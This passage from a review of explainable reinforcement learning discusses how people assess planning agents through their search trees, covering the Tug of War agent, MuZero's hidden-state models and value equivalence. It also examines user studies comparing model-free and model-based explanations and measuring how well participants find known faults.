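*Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) shows part of a real tree from decision point 22 of a game. The agent's best four purchases had values of 0.162, 0.112, 0.080 and 0.079, so it rated its chance of winning at no more than about 16%. A model-free explanation would give only these values. The tree also shows four enemy replies to the best purchase, which left the agent with values of 0.162, 0.496, 0.531 and 0.646. An assessor could see from this that the agent's low estimate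 depended on one reply, because it rated its chances at about even or better against any of the other three.

The green line of play in the display was the principal variation, the sequence in which both sides always choose their best move according to the agent. Every step along it has the same value, 0.162, because minimax carries the leaf value back to the current state.

### The tree as a theory

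Dodge and colleagues suggest reading the tree as the agent's theory of how the game could go. The agent assumes the leaf values as axioms and derives its choice of action from them by minimax, like a theorem. The choice is therefore correct if the leaf values are.

In this analogy, the predicted states are premises too, because the choice also depends on them. A tree with perfect leaf values would still lead to a bad purchase if the transition model mispredicted which troops would be in which lane. But an assessor can test a predicted state by waiting 30 seconds and looking at the game.

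The delivery robot gives the simplest case. Suppose the assessor knows that the bridge is closed half the time. She sees 0.1 in the tree, knows it is wrong, and can redo the sum:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

The road is worth 8, so the robot should take it. She doesn't need to know exactly how often the bridge is closed, only that it is closed on more than one trip in four. If the bridge is closed with probability p, it is worth 10 − 8p, which is below 8 when p exceeds 0.25.

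If she knows nothing about the bridge, she can observe how often it is closed. Suppose it is closed on five of the next ten trips. If the true probability of closure were 0.1, as the robot's model predicts, five or more closures would happen in only about one of every 600 sets of ten trips, so she has strong evidence against the model. An assessor who saw only the value of 9.2 could not draw this conclusion, because belief B gives the same value and under it five or more closures would happen more than a third of the time.

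Predictions are harder to test in Tug of War because each one assumes a particular pair of purchases. The assessor has to find the branch that matches what both players bought, and there may be none if the agent never considered the enemy's actual purchase. If the enemy departs from the principal variation, the agent is not necessarily at fault, because that variation assumes the reply that would hurt the agent most, and a weak opponent may well miss it.

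The transition model also returns a single state, although the fighting is partly random. Khanna and colleagues trained it to minimise the average squared error, so its best prediction is the average of the possible results. If a clash leaves either four marines or none with equal probability, the best prediction is two, which never happens. A small mismatch in troop numbers is therefore poor evidence of a fault. The tree can't show how likely the agent considers each result of a clash, whereas the robot's 0.1 did so for the bridge.

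The leaf values are much harder to check. In this agent, they come from the same network that ranks actions, which the researchers trained with model-free reinforcement learning by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The value of a final state is the Q-value of the best action there. So each branch of this model-based explanation ends in a model-free one, and the assessor has the same difficulty with it as with the robot's 9.2. One participant in the studies by Dodge and colleagues asked, "Where does the % come from?"

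The designers reduced the problem a little by splitting each leaf value into eight probabilities. Four are the chances that each nexus will be destroyed, and the other four are the chances that each will be the weakest after 40 rounds. They add up to 1 because the game must end in one of these eight ways. An assessor can see, for example, that the agent predicts it will win by destroying the top enemy nexus, but can't see why it predicts this.

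She could check leaf values in bulk by counting how often states the agent rates at 0.8 lead to a win, but this would take many games. Occasionally she can tell from the game's rules that a value is wrong. Lam and colleagues found a branch in which the agent predicted that its nexus would have almost no health left at decision point 26, which should have meant defeat. The search continued to decision point 27 anyway, and the leaf evaluation gave this impossible state some chance of a win.

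### False predictions in a faithful tree

They also found errors in the transition model. In one tree, the agent predicted that its bottom nexus would have almost no health at decision point 39 and noticeably more at decision point 40, even though damage to a nexus is permanent in Tug of War. In another, it predicted two enemy immortals in the bottom lane, although the enemy had no building that could produce them.

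These trees had high fidelity and low model accuracy. Lam and colleagues call the search tree a "sound certificate" of the decision because it records the calculation that produced the choice, and that calculation did include a nexus that heals. If the interface had corrected the health bar, the display would have matched the game more closely but shown the agent's calculation less faithfully, and nobody would have found the error.

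A faithful tree reproduces the agent's errors, so an assessor can use it to find them. She only has to know that a nexus can't heal; she doesn't need to know which purchase was best or be a stronger player than the agent. She may also find the error before it causes any harm, since a false prediction on a rejected branch often leaves the choice unchanged, though the same prediction could decide a close game later.

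Lam and colleagues suspect that both errors came from gaps in training. The agent usually wins, so it rarely saw its own nexus close to destruction late in training. It also rarely used immortals in the bottom lane. This gives an assessor a reason to check predictions about unusual situations most closely.

### What pruning leaves out

The full tree is too large for the agent to calculate or for a person to inspect. If each player had 1,000 possible purchases, two rounds would produce a trillion final states. The agent prunes these to 3,000, and the interface shows only a handful of those. The agent's pruning and the interface's selection have different consequences for an assessor.

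The agent's own pruning is part of how it decides, because it can never choose a purchase that it drops at the first step. The same network ranks the purchases and estimates the leaf values. If it underrates some type of purchase, the agent may discard every example before the transition model predicts anything about it. An assessor who asks why the agent didn't buy immortals would then find no predicted future in which it did. The faithful answer would be that the network gave immortals a low score, which is a model-free explanation. The agent can also drop a strong enemy reply in this way. It would then overrate its own position, and the tree would not show the danger.

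The interface shows only some of the purchases and replies, which changes only what people see, and the researchers tried several versions of this selection. Mai and colleagues showed the four best purchases on paper, along with four replies to the best one. Dodge and colleagues' later interactive version showed the five best purchases with one reply to each, and let people add more. Khanna and colleagues showed five of the 20 purchases: the best two, the median and the worst two.

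Each selection supports only some conclusions. The best five purchases may differ by a single marine building, so an assessor learns little from them about what the agent rejected. The worst two show what kind of purchase the agent rates poorly, but only among the 20 that were good enough to pass the first cut. Showing only one reply per purchase would have hidden the most useful fact at decision point 22, that the agent's chances looked about even or better against the other three replies.

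Some questions need more information than any such selection shows. Several participants wanted to know why the agent left minerals unspent. To answer that, an assessor would need to see all the purchases that use up the minerals, including those the agent dropped. Dodge and colleagues suggest letting people query the tree for a whole class of actions. The starting view would still matter a great deal, since 10 of the 21 people whose recordings they analysed only panned and zoomed the tree.

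### Errors that grow with depth

A planning agent feeds each predicted state back into its transition model to get the next one. If the model is right 95% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that a whole sequence is right falls quickly:

| Steps ahead | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

Real errors are rarely independent. A wrongly predicted state may be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction more likely to be wrong too. Some errors fade, as when the model miscounts marines that are about to die anyway. But *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that learn to simulate their environment, lists compounding prediction errors among the field's persistent challenges.

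The Tug of War agent limits the problem by looking only two rounds ahead, but this makes it rely more on the leaf evaluation. At decision point 8, up to 30 rounds may remain after the search stops, and the leaf value has to account for all of them. A deeper tree would replace part of the leaf value, which an assessor has to take on trust, with predicted events that she can check, though the later predictions would be less reliable.

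Search can compound prediction errors by favouring actions whose value is overestimated. When an agent picks the highest of 20 uncertain estimates, that estimate is more likely than a typical one to be too high. The action at the top of the display therefore needs more careful checking than those below it.

### Predictions that people cannot read

The explanations so far depend on people being able to read the predicted states. Lam and colleagues warn that this becomes harder as agents work with data closer to raw images, and hardest when agents search over internal states that have no predefined meaning. MuZero, the planning agent that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, searches over such states.

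MuZero has three networks. The first converts what the agent observes, such as a board or a screen, into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and a reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy, which indicates promising actions. MuZero builds its search tree entirely from hidden states after the first step. An assessor who opened the tree could read the actions, rewards and values, but not the events the agent predicts. Although the agent is model-based, the readable part of its tree is little more than a model-free explanation.

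*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that MuZero's model learns to predict rewards, policies and values over several steps. As long as these predictions are right, the training does not require a hidden state to record where the pieces are.

Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provides a theoretical basis for this approach. It uses the Bellman update, which calculates what a state is worth from the worth of the states that may follow it. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a value, the update is

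(𝒯v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)]

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same update for every combination of policy and value function, even if they differ in every other way.

The delivery robot shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a trip over the bridge can end in three ways: the robot gets across (worth 10), turns back (worth 2) or arrives late (worth 6). The first model below matches the real bridge, and the second does not:

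Model 1: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

Model 2: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2

Model 2 contains no closures and predicts delays that never happen, but with this value function it gives the same result as the true model. The two models give different results only when the values change. If frozen food makes turning back worth 0, Model 1 gives 9.0 and Model 2 still gives 9.2.

That is one case of a general result. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the more policies and value functions a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify, until only the true one remains. Value equivalence is appealing because a designer can stop well before that point. A small model may be good enough for the agent even though it would be a poor simulator. The survey describes such a model as deliberately inaccurate about observations and accurate about values, which is nearly the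 opposite of what an assessor wants from a prediction.

### What MuZero's model gets right

A follow-up paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), uses MuZero as an extended example. MuZero's training pushes its model towards value equivalence but does not guarantee it, so He and colleagues measured how close the model gets. They trained 30 MuZero agents for Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, two simple control tasks, and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted over the next few steps with the rewards the same actions actually brought.

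For actions the agent itself would take, the errors were close to zero over short stretches and grew steadily over longer ones, up to 10 steps in the control tasks and 5 in Breakout. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the agent's own behaviour. In tests of every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two environments, the error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take.

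In another test, He and colleagues removed the policy network's guidance so that the search could explore any action. Planning with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but far less well than planning with the true rules. They conclude that the policy network normally keeps the search to actions whose results the model predicts fairly well.

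An assessor who asks why the agent did not do something else is asking about an action the agent rarely takes, and the model is least accurate for such actions. Its prediction may faithfully explain why the agent rejected the action even if it is inaccurate about what would have happened. All three test environments were deterministic, and He and colleagues caution against extending the results to agents whose models have additional training goals.

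The evidence is also mixed on how much search contributes to MuZero's choices. He et al. cite an earlier study in which planning during play improved little on the policy network alone in most domains, but in their own tests, planning did substantially better than sampling actions from the policy network. Where planning adds nothing, a search tree may accurately record a calculation that did not affect the decision.

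### World models that produce images

One remedy is to translate the hidden states back into something people can see. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with a decoder, a fourth network that turns a hidden state into a picture of the board or screen. They did this for 9×9 Go, Gomoku and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder had little effect on playing strength overall, although results varied between the Atari games.

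In the board games, the decoded pictures were accurate for the first few predicted moves but blurred by the 20th. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman and the ball in Pong. The model was trained to predict only five steps ahead, and beyond that its Atari predictions drifted far from the real game. MuZero still played effectively, and Guei and colleagues argue that planning corrects many of the model's errors, though very large search trees could make MuZero play worse.

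The decoder creates a new fidelity problem, because its images may omit information that the hidden state contains. In Breakout, it failed to draw the ball even from the hidden state of the current screen, with no prediction involved. Yet the agent averaged about 359 points, against 383 without a decoder, and such a score seems hard to reach without any information about the ball. The hidden state probably contained that information in a form the decoder did not pick up. When a decoder is trained to reproduce whole screens, getting a few pixels wrong adds little to its training error. Objective mismatch causes the same problem for transition models.

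When a decoded picture is wrong, an assessor can't tell from the picture whether the agent made a false prediction or the decoder drew it badly. The Tug of War display avoids this ambiguity because it shows the troop counts and health values the agent used in its calculation.

Other agents learn to predict images from the start. Zidan and colleagues write a world model in general form as

p(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

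where s is the hidden state, r is the reward and o is the observation, such as a camera image. MuZero's model leaves out o, which is the part that people could read. The Dreamer agents include it, because they learn their hidden states partly by reconstructing what they observe, but they do not consult their predictions when they act. MuZero does consult its predictions, but people can't watch them.

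Larger systems show the same split. Zidan and colleagues describe OpenAI's Sora, which generates video, and Google DeepMind's Genie, which generates interactive environments. People can watch the output of both. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which supports robot planning, belongs to a family of models that predict internal representations of a scene rather than its pixels.

Some recent driving systems also plan in hidden states. LCDrive, for example, alternates between proposing actions and predicting their results in a hidden state before it commits to a path. Such a system contains the predicted futures that an assessor would most want to see, but only as lists of numbers. If its designers added a decoder to turn these into video, the assessor would face the same problem as with Breakout, because a video of an empty road might mean either that the car had failed to predict a pedestrian or that the decoder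 had failed to draw one.

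## The same agent explained in both ways: the direct comparison

Only one study seems to have tested both kinds of explanation on a single agent. Dodge and colleagues ran this study, their Study Two, with 22 students, using the planning agent from Tug of War. Half the students saw the futures the agent predicted, while the other half saw only how highly it rated each purchase. The students who saw predictions wrote more than twice as many remarks that drew on the explanation, and a few of them spotted a false prediction. But the study is small, and it doesn't establish whether the predictions helped because of what they contained or because they gave students more to look at.

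### One agent for both groups

The study grew out of the 4-Towers results, in which Anderson and colleagues found no explanation that worked well in all situations. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe their suspicion that people struggle to form a coherent mental model of an agent because the agent has no coherent model itself. The 4-Towers agent had only its learned values and no model of the game for participants to discover, whereas a planning agent does have one.

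Both groups judged the same planning agent, but the model-free group saw a shortened version of its tree. This showed the current state of the game and the agent's five best purchases with their values. The group could add more purchases to the display but couldn't see what the agent predicted would follow them. The model-based group could also see the enemy's most damaging reply to a purchase, the state the agent predicted would follow, and one more round of purchases, replies and predicted states.

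This gave the researchers good control over the comparison, but the values that the model-free group saw came from a search two rounds deep. A real model-free agent would have rated the purchases without searching, and might have rated them differently. Both groups were therefore judging an agent that has a model. The study tests what people lose when they see a planning agent's values without its predictions, but it can't test the suspicion that prompted it, which concerned agents without a model. The narrower question is still of practical use to anybody designing a display for a planning agent.

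### The review, step by step

Participants in both groups followed After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a fixed sequence of questions for judging an agent. The US Army devised after-action review in the mid-1970s. After an exercise, soldiers discuss what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and what to do better next time. Medical teams and fire crews have since adopted the method, and Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found a moderate benefit overall. Dodge and colleagues adapted the group discussion into a procedure for one person assessing one agent. They worried that without a set procedure, two people might reach different verdicts on the same agent only because they used different methods.

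In Study Two the procedure went like this:

1. A researcher explained the game, the display and the rules of the session.
2. The researcher explained what the agent was trying to achieve.
3. Participants had four minutes to write down what they thought should happen next.
4. They watched a replay of what the agent and its opponent did.
5. They had two minutes to study the explanation, then four minutes to write down what had happened, why, and anything good, bad or interesting about it.
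6. On the same sheet, they wrote what they would change about the agent's decisions.
7. At the end of the session, they completed a final questionnaire.

Participants repeated steps 3 to 6 for seven decision points: 6, 7, 11, 17, 20, 26 and 36. The researchers chose these because they had a large effect on the game, which the agent won at decision point 37. Up to five people took part in each session. Nobody could open an explanation early, because they needed a code that the researcher read out.

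Predicting first gives an assessor something to compare with the agent's choice. Someone who has just written that the agent should buy marines will want to know why it bought banelings. Dodge and colleagues suspect that predicting helped people learn because it made them explain the game to themselves before anyone explained it to them. They didn't test the effect of predicting separately, and since both groups made predictions, it can't account for a difference between them.

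An assessor ultimately has to decide whether to rely on the agent, but Study Two's results don't show whether either explanation changed participants' willingness to do so from one decision to the next. In the earlier Study One, 11 other students worked from paper drawings of the tree, and the researchers asked them at each stage whether they would let the AI make these decisions for them. The researchers dropped that question from the repeated steps in Study Two. Participants also filled in a prediction sheet for every decision point, but Dodge and colleagues do not report how many of the predictions were right. Scoring them might have been awkward, because participants were asked what "should" happen and some may have given advice instead of a forecast.

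Other researchers have since built software for the same kind of review. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) presents a tool for teams of people and AI agents. The tool plays back a mission from the human's and the agent's points of view side by side, marks the decision points on the play bar, and lets the user question a language model about what the agent was doing.

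### What the participants wrote

To compare the groups, the researchers counted "explanation-informed statements", their term for remarks that drew on the explanation and concerned the agent's reasoning at some decision point. They did not count remarks about the agent's behaviour alone, opinions about how it ought to play, or guesses about its reasoning that did not use the explanation.

The researchers sorted the statements into three types. In an observation, the participant reports what the explanation shows, for example that the agent bought a baneling building because it predicted more enemy marines. An inference goes beyond what the explanation shows, as when one participant concluded that the agent was planning to win in as few rounds as possible. In a bug report, the participant identifies a flaw in the agent's reasoning.

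| | Model-free group | Model-based group |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences | 9 | 16 |
| Bug reports | 4 | 9 |
| All explanation-informed statements | 20 | 48 |
| Participants who made at least one | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The model-based group made more statements of every type, mostly because more of its participants used the explanation at all. Ten participants in that group made at least one such statement, averaging 4.8 each, compared with five in the model-free group, who averaged 4.0.

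Observations, the simplest type of statement, account for 16 of the 28 statements by which the model-based group led. They show that people read the display and understood it well enough to repeat part of it, but an assessor has to do more than that. Bug reports, which matter most for finding faults, made up about a fifth of the statements in each group. The researchers also used that category for remarks that the explanation was confusing, so the counts of 4 and 9 may overstate how many flaws people thought they had found.

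According to the text, 50 written responses passed the filter, but the table of results adds up to 68. Dodge's doctoral thesis, *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (2022), repeats both numbers without comment. The researchers may have counted some responses under more than one type. They don't say so, but it would fit their use of the Jaccard index, which compares sets of labels, to measure agreement between coders. If so, the 20 and the 48 count labels, and there were fewer separate remarks.

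The total number of responses is also unclear. Dodge and colleagues give it as 132, from 22 people answering six questions each, but participants answered the questions at seven decision points, which would make 924. More than a third of all answers drew on the explanation if the total was 132, but only about one in 20 did if it was 924. In the latter case, even the model-based group mostly wrote about the game.

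### Disputed strategy and false predictions

The paper includes all four bug reports from the model-free group. Three participants wrote them, all near the end of the task. In three of the reports, participants asked why the agent bought nothing, or left resources unspent, at decision point 36. In the fourth, the participant asked why the agent did not commit to destroying the bottom nexus, which was already much weaker.

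Dodge and colleagues describe these reports as disagreements with the agent's strategy. A good player could have made the same complaints after watching the replay alone. Whether the reports meet the researchers' own definition is also debatable, since it excludes opinions about how the agent should play. Excluding them would sharpen the contrast between the groups, because the model-free group would then have no bug reports.

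The complaints about decision point 36 may also have been mistaken, since the agent won one round later. If it was about to win whatever it bought, it could have rated saving and spending almost equally, and leaving minerals unspent would not have hurt its chances. A participant who saw two nearly equal values could not tell whether they were close because the purchase would not help or because the agent would win without it. A predicted state in which the enemy's nexus was gone would have made this clear. Still, one person in the model-based group made a similar complaint about unspent minerals, so showing predictions did not resolve this for everyone.

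The paper quotes seven other critical remarks from the model-based group, all made by the same three people and all about something the agent predicted. One participant wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong," but later checked again and noted that the prediction had been correct. Three other remarks are about the opponent. In one of these, the agent had strengthened the bottom lane against an attack that came from the top. The remaining three are about how the agent expected to win. Two participants noticed that it still predicted victory by destroying the top enemy nexus, and one of them thought this was wrong because the agent was doing so well in the bottom lane.

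Criticism of this sort is harder to dismiss because a replay can show that a prediction about the marines is false. Dodge and colleagues call this falsification, after Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory has to make claims that observation could refute. An argument over whether to save minerals may never be settled, because the assessor can trust her own judgement and the designer can trust the agent's.

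However, a false prediction is not always a fault, and most of the seven remarks do not prove one. An unexpected attack may only reflect the search's cautious assumption about the enemy, and a wrong marine count may only reflect chance in the fighting. A forecast about which nexus will fall cannot be checked until the game ends. One participant's observation that the agent *kept* assuming an attack on the bottom lane probably comes closest to proving a fault, because a forecast that fails repeatedly in the same direction gives an assessor good reason to look further, even if a single failure does not.

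People also didn't always need the tree to see what the agent expected. A model-free participant wrote that the "AI doesn't appear to consider killing bottom lane to be an avenue to victory". Two people in the model-based group noticed nearly the same thing. The purchases in the shortened display came with a small bar chart that divided the likely outcomes of the game by nexus, and the participant may well have read it there. If so, the three remarks about how the agent expected to win don't show an advantage specific to model-based explanations. The other four do, because they depend on a predicted enemy reply or a predicted number of troops, and the shortened display had neither.

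### How people used the tree

Ten participants, five in each group, only panned and zoomed, treating the interactive tree as a fixed picture. Five others in the model-based group opened further predicted futures 50 times in all, 20 of them by one person. They usually began with the second-best purchase and worked down the list. Four of them filled the screen this way and then looked it over. This suggests that the opening view showed in full only the future that followed the best purchase. In the model-free group, where no futures were available, five people added purchases to the display 155 times in all. They also moved the boxes around more than the other group, apparently to compare similar purchases side by side. One of them grouped all the purchases that would produce three to five marines and one or two banelings in the top lane.

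Dodge and colleagues do not discuss it, but the lists of who did what show that two of the three people whose remarks challenged the agent's predictions only panned and zoomed, and never opened another branch. One of these two was the person who checked the marines. They seem to have needed only a single predicted line of play and a replay to compare it with. The person who opened the most branches is not among the critics the paper quotes.

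With only three critics, this is no more than a hint, but it is useful to designers. A large tree may matter less to an assessor than one clear prediction she can check within the next round. For the delivery robot, this would mean displaying "bridge open: 90%" prominently and leaving the rest of the tree for anyone who wants it.

### Effort and frustration

At the end of the session, 15 of the 22 participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task was. Higher scores mean more demand, effort or frustration.

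| Median rating | Model-free group | Model-based group |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 14.5 | 11 |
| Effort | 15.5 | 13 |
| Frustration | 3 | 9 |

The two groups gave the same median for time pressure, 13, and nearly the same for how well they thought they had done.

The model-free group had less to read but found the task more demanding, plausibly because they had to work out for themselves what the display left out. To explain why the agent bought banelings, someone with only a value has to imagine what the agent might be expecting, which the tree would show. The reward bars in the 4-Towers experiment may have been demanding for the same reason.

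The frustration ratings surprised the researchers, who suggest that frustration reflects excess load, especially load that doesn't help with the task, such as repeatedly looking up what a symbol means. Several comments fit this reading. One model-based participant could not connect the shapes on the screen with the troops they represented, and another complained that the boxes were so far apart that looking between them took time. But a model-free participant also had trouble with the shapes, so the symbols alone can't explain the difference between the groups. Both groups had two minutes with each explanation, and the model-based group had far more to get through.

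These ratings are the weakest of the study's results. A third of the participants did not respond, and Dodge and colleagues don't say how many of the 15 who did were in each group. If each median comes from seven or eight people, one or two different answers could move it by several points. The questionnaire also asked about the whole session, including all the writing, so the ratings don't measure the explanations alone.

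### More information, or information of another kind?

Dodge and colleagues call their study qualitative, write that it is too small for a meaningful statistical comparison between the groups, and warn against generalising from it. The clearest difference to test is in how many people made any explanation-informed statement, 5 of 11 in one group and 10 of 11 in the other. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.06. If the type of explanation made no difference, random assignment would still produce a split at least this uneven about six times in 100. The result is suggestive but narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

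The larger gap, between 20 statements and 48, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few talkative people can produce most of a group's statements. A test that treated the statements as 68 independent events would be wrong, since the study effectively has 22 data points.

The researchers' method of selecting statements may also have favoured the model-based group. They kept a response only if it gave clear evidence that the explanation had informed it. Participants' use of predictions is easy to recognise from phrases such as "assuming an attack" or "predicting that the opponent marines would increase". Their use of values is harder to recognise, because a participant who noticed that banelings had the highest value might write only that the agent preferred banelings, and a coder could easily take that for a comment on its behaviour. Two researchers separately coded 44% of the responses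 and reached 81.2% agreement on the type of statement, but the paper reports no such figure for the earlier decisions about which responses to keep.

Even a correct count would not show that people were right, because nobody scored the statements for accuracy. Someone who misread the tree and reported a flaw that was not there would have added one to the total, just like someone who found a real flaw. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that their task shows how broad and deep people's mental models were, but little or nothing about whether those models were accurate or useful.

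The hardest problem is that the two displays differed in the amount of information as well as the kind. The model-based group saw everything the other group saw and much more. People who are shown more have more to write about, whatever kind of information it is. They may also prefer explanations that contain more. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), 82 people judged sample explanations of an agent and favoured those with ample information and those that dealt with the agent's overall strategy. If the researchers had shown the model-free group another 20 purchases with their values, that group might have written more too.

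Two facts suggest that the amount of information each group saw does not explain the whole difference between them. The model-free group could add as many purchases as they liked, and some added dozens, yet their bug reports still only disputed strategy. And however many values they saw, they could not have reported that the prediction of marines was wrong, because a value contains no such prediction. The difference in what the critics wrote is therefore stronger evidence than the difference in how much each group wrote, even though it rests on only three people's remarks.

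The extra material included the enemy's expected reply, the predicted state of the battlefield and the agent's own next purchase, which one participant particularly valued seeing. Three of the four remarks that needed the tree were about the opponent, so showing the expected reply alone might have provided much of the benefit. The result may therefore not apply to an agent with no opponent, such as the delivery robot.

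### A design that would separate the causes

An experiment with four groups could separate amount from kind. Everyone would judge the same planning agent:

| | Small display | Large display |
|---|---|---|
| Values only | Two purchases with their values | Many purchases with their values |
| Predicted states | One purchase with the state predicted to follow | Several purchases with the states predicted to follow |

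If the kind of information matters, the groups with predicted states should do better at both sizes. If only the amount matters, both large displays should do better than both small ones. The researchers would have to match the displays by reading time, since a picture of a battlefield takes longer to absorb than a number.

A fifth group could see a tree with predicted states from some other game. Anyone who used the tree's content should soon notice that its predictions kept failing. If people in this group wrote as many observations and inferences as those with the real tree, and rarely noticed anything wrong, that would suggest the count in Study Two mostly measures how much participants were given to write about.

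The outcome measure also needs to change. Participants could predict the agent's choice in new situations, look for faults the researchers already knew about, and state when they would rely on the agent, all of which can be scored. The same research group later scored people against a list of known faults, but that study tested the AAR/AI procedure, and everyone in it used model-based explanations.

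Such an experiment would also need many more people than the 11 in Study Two. If 60% of people would use a values-only explanation and 80% would use one with predictions, a worthwhile improvement, an ordinary comparison of two groups would need about 80 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testing the original suspicion would require a second agent. Researchers could train a model-free agent to copy the planning agent's choices as closely as possible, then explain each agent using only its own values. If people still formed better mental models of the planning agent, the reason might be that its values are more coherent. If they understood both agents equally well, the planning agent's advantage would be that explanations can also show its predictions.

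No later study appears to have repeated the comparison. The original researchers found the results encouraging enough to continue with model-based explanations alone. *Beyond Value* (2022), for example, presents a tool that lets people query the Tug of War agent's decisions and view the results as search trees that include the predicted states.

Studies by other researchers have each tested only one of the two kinds of explanation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), 37 people received explanations based on a world model and 33 received none, so the comparison can't show whether values would have helped them just as much. *State2Explanation* (2023) showed values to one group in a 75-person study using the game Connect 4, but compared them with explanations based on concepts from the game, which included no predicted states. *Experiential Explanations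 for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used prediction tasks to compare its own method with an explanation based on Q-values, but that method does not show a search tree either.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) comes somewhat closer to a direct comparison, because it tested explanations that show the outcome of an action the agent did not take. In its main study, 147 people each saw one type of explanation and judged which of two things an agent cared about more, such as driving fast or changing lanes. People can often answer a question about preferences from values alone, as the reward bars showed, so this task is a weak test of whether predicted outcomes help. A task with two agents that had the same preferences but expected different things would be a much better test.

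## Finding faults in the agent's reasoning

Nobody in Study Two checked whether the flaws that people reported were real. To check this, researchers need an agent with known faults. Khanna and colleagues prepared one, again in Tug of War, and showed every participant its predictions. People still missed most of the faults, even with a procedure to guide them.

### Failures and faults

Khanna and colleagues take the terms "failure" and "fault" from software engineering. A failure is a decision that the assessor can see and does not consider good enough. A fault is the underlying error that causes the failure. To localise a fault, the assessor has to point to the part of the explanation that contains the error.

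A fault can exist for a long time without causing a failure. Suppose the delivery robot's model gives the bridge a 0.2 chance of being closed when the true chance is 0.1. The robot values the bridge at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 and takes it, which is the right choice because the road is worth 8. If the city then improves the road so that it is worth 8.8, the robot switches to the road, although the bridge is really worth 9.2. An assessor who had watched only the robot's choices would have seen no sign of the fault before the switch.

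Whether a decision counts as a failure depends on the assessor's standards, so the researchers looked for objective errors, such as predictions that broke the rules of the game. They wrote scripts to search the agent's trees for these errors and checked the results by hand. They settled on ten faults, five in the leaf evaluation and five in the transition model.

### One fault of each type

Both of the following examples come from decision point 8. The leaf-evaluation fault lies two rounds ahead, where the tree branches into the agent's possible second purchases. The leaf evaluation puts the agent's chance of winning above 99% if it buys one marine building at that point, but at 0.1% if it buys two. One extra marine building can't turn near-certain victory into near-certain defeat, so at least one of these values must be wrong. The 0.1% is probably the wrong one, because a third, similar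 purchase option also leads to a predicted win. The leaf evaluation appears to have swapped the two players' chances.

The transition fault concerns the enemy's immortals. An assessor can find it by counting:

1. In this branch, the enemy buys its only building that produces immortals.
2. Each building produces one unit per round.
3. The enemy can therefore have at most one immortal at the next decision point.
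4. The predicted state contains two.

### What the values alone would show

An assessor who saw only action values could find the leaf-evaluation fault by comparing similar purchases, provided that the display included both of them. If they were options in the current round, 99% next to 0.1% would look absurd. But they were options in the following round, and minimax hides the error. Leaving aside the enemy's replies, the agent carries back the highest value among its second purchases:

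max(0.99, 0.99, 0.001) = 0.99

Correcting the last value to 0.99 would not change the value of the first purchase, so a display of current purchases would not reveal the fault.

The opposite error would be more dangerous. If all three second purchases led to defeat but the leaf evaluation rated one of them at 0.99, the agent would carry that 0.99 back to the first purchase, which would then look like a near-certain win. An assessor who saw only that value would have no reason to doubt it.

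The transition fault can affect the values, but it isn't directly visible in them because they contain no troop counts. An extra immortal makes the enemy look stronger, so the leaf evaluation may be too low. If this error gives a purchase a value of 0.60 instead of 0.70, the assessor sees only the 0.60, which looks plausible.

Most of the other faults would also be invisible. In three of the five leaf-evaluation faults, the value contradicts the predicted state. In one of these, the predicted state shows the agent's own nexus with no health left, which means defeat, yet the agent expects to win. In another fault, the agent estimates a 76% chance of winning through the bottom lane, where it has bought nothing, and a 20% chance through the top. The total of 96% looks fine, so the assessor needs the split by nexus to notice the fault.

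### How many faults people found

The experiment had 65 participants, each with at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and no classes in AI or machine learning. A coin flip assigned 33 to use AAR/AI and 32 to work without it. After a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes, they watched a game they knew the agent would lose and looked for problems at decision points 8 and 15. They could spend up to 40 minutes on each.

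Both groups saw the same tree, with the same ten faults. Both also predicted the agent's next purchase and described what it then did, so the group without AAR/AI had some structure too. The AAR/AI participants also had to say why they thought the agent had acted that way and what they would change. They could label each problem they found, and they had to finish one row of the tree before starting another.

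Participants could earn two points per fault, one for marking its location and one for describing it. A partly correct description earned half a point. Recall is a participant's points divided by the 20 available. Precision is the same points divided by twice the number of problems the participant reported.

| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
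| Recall, all ten faults | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Recall, leaf-evaluation faults | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Recall, transition faults | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Precision, all reports | 0.179 | 0.116 |

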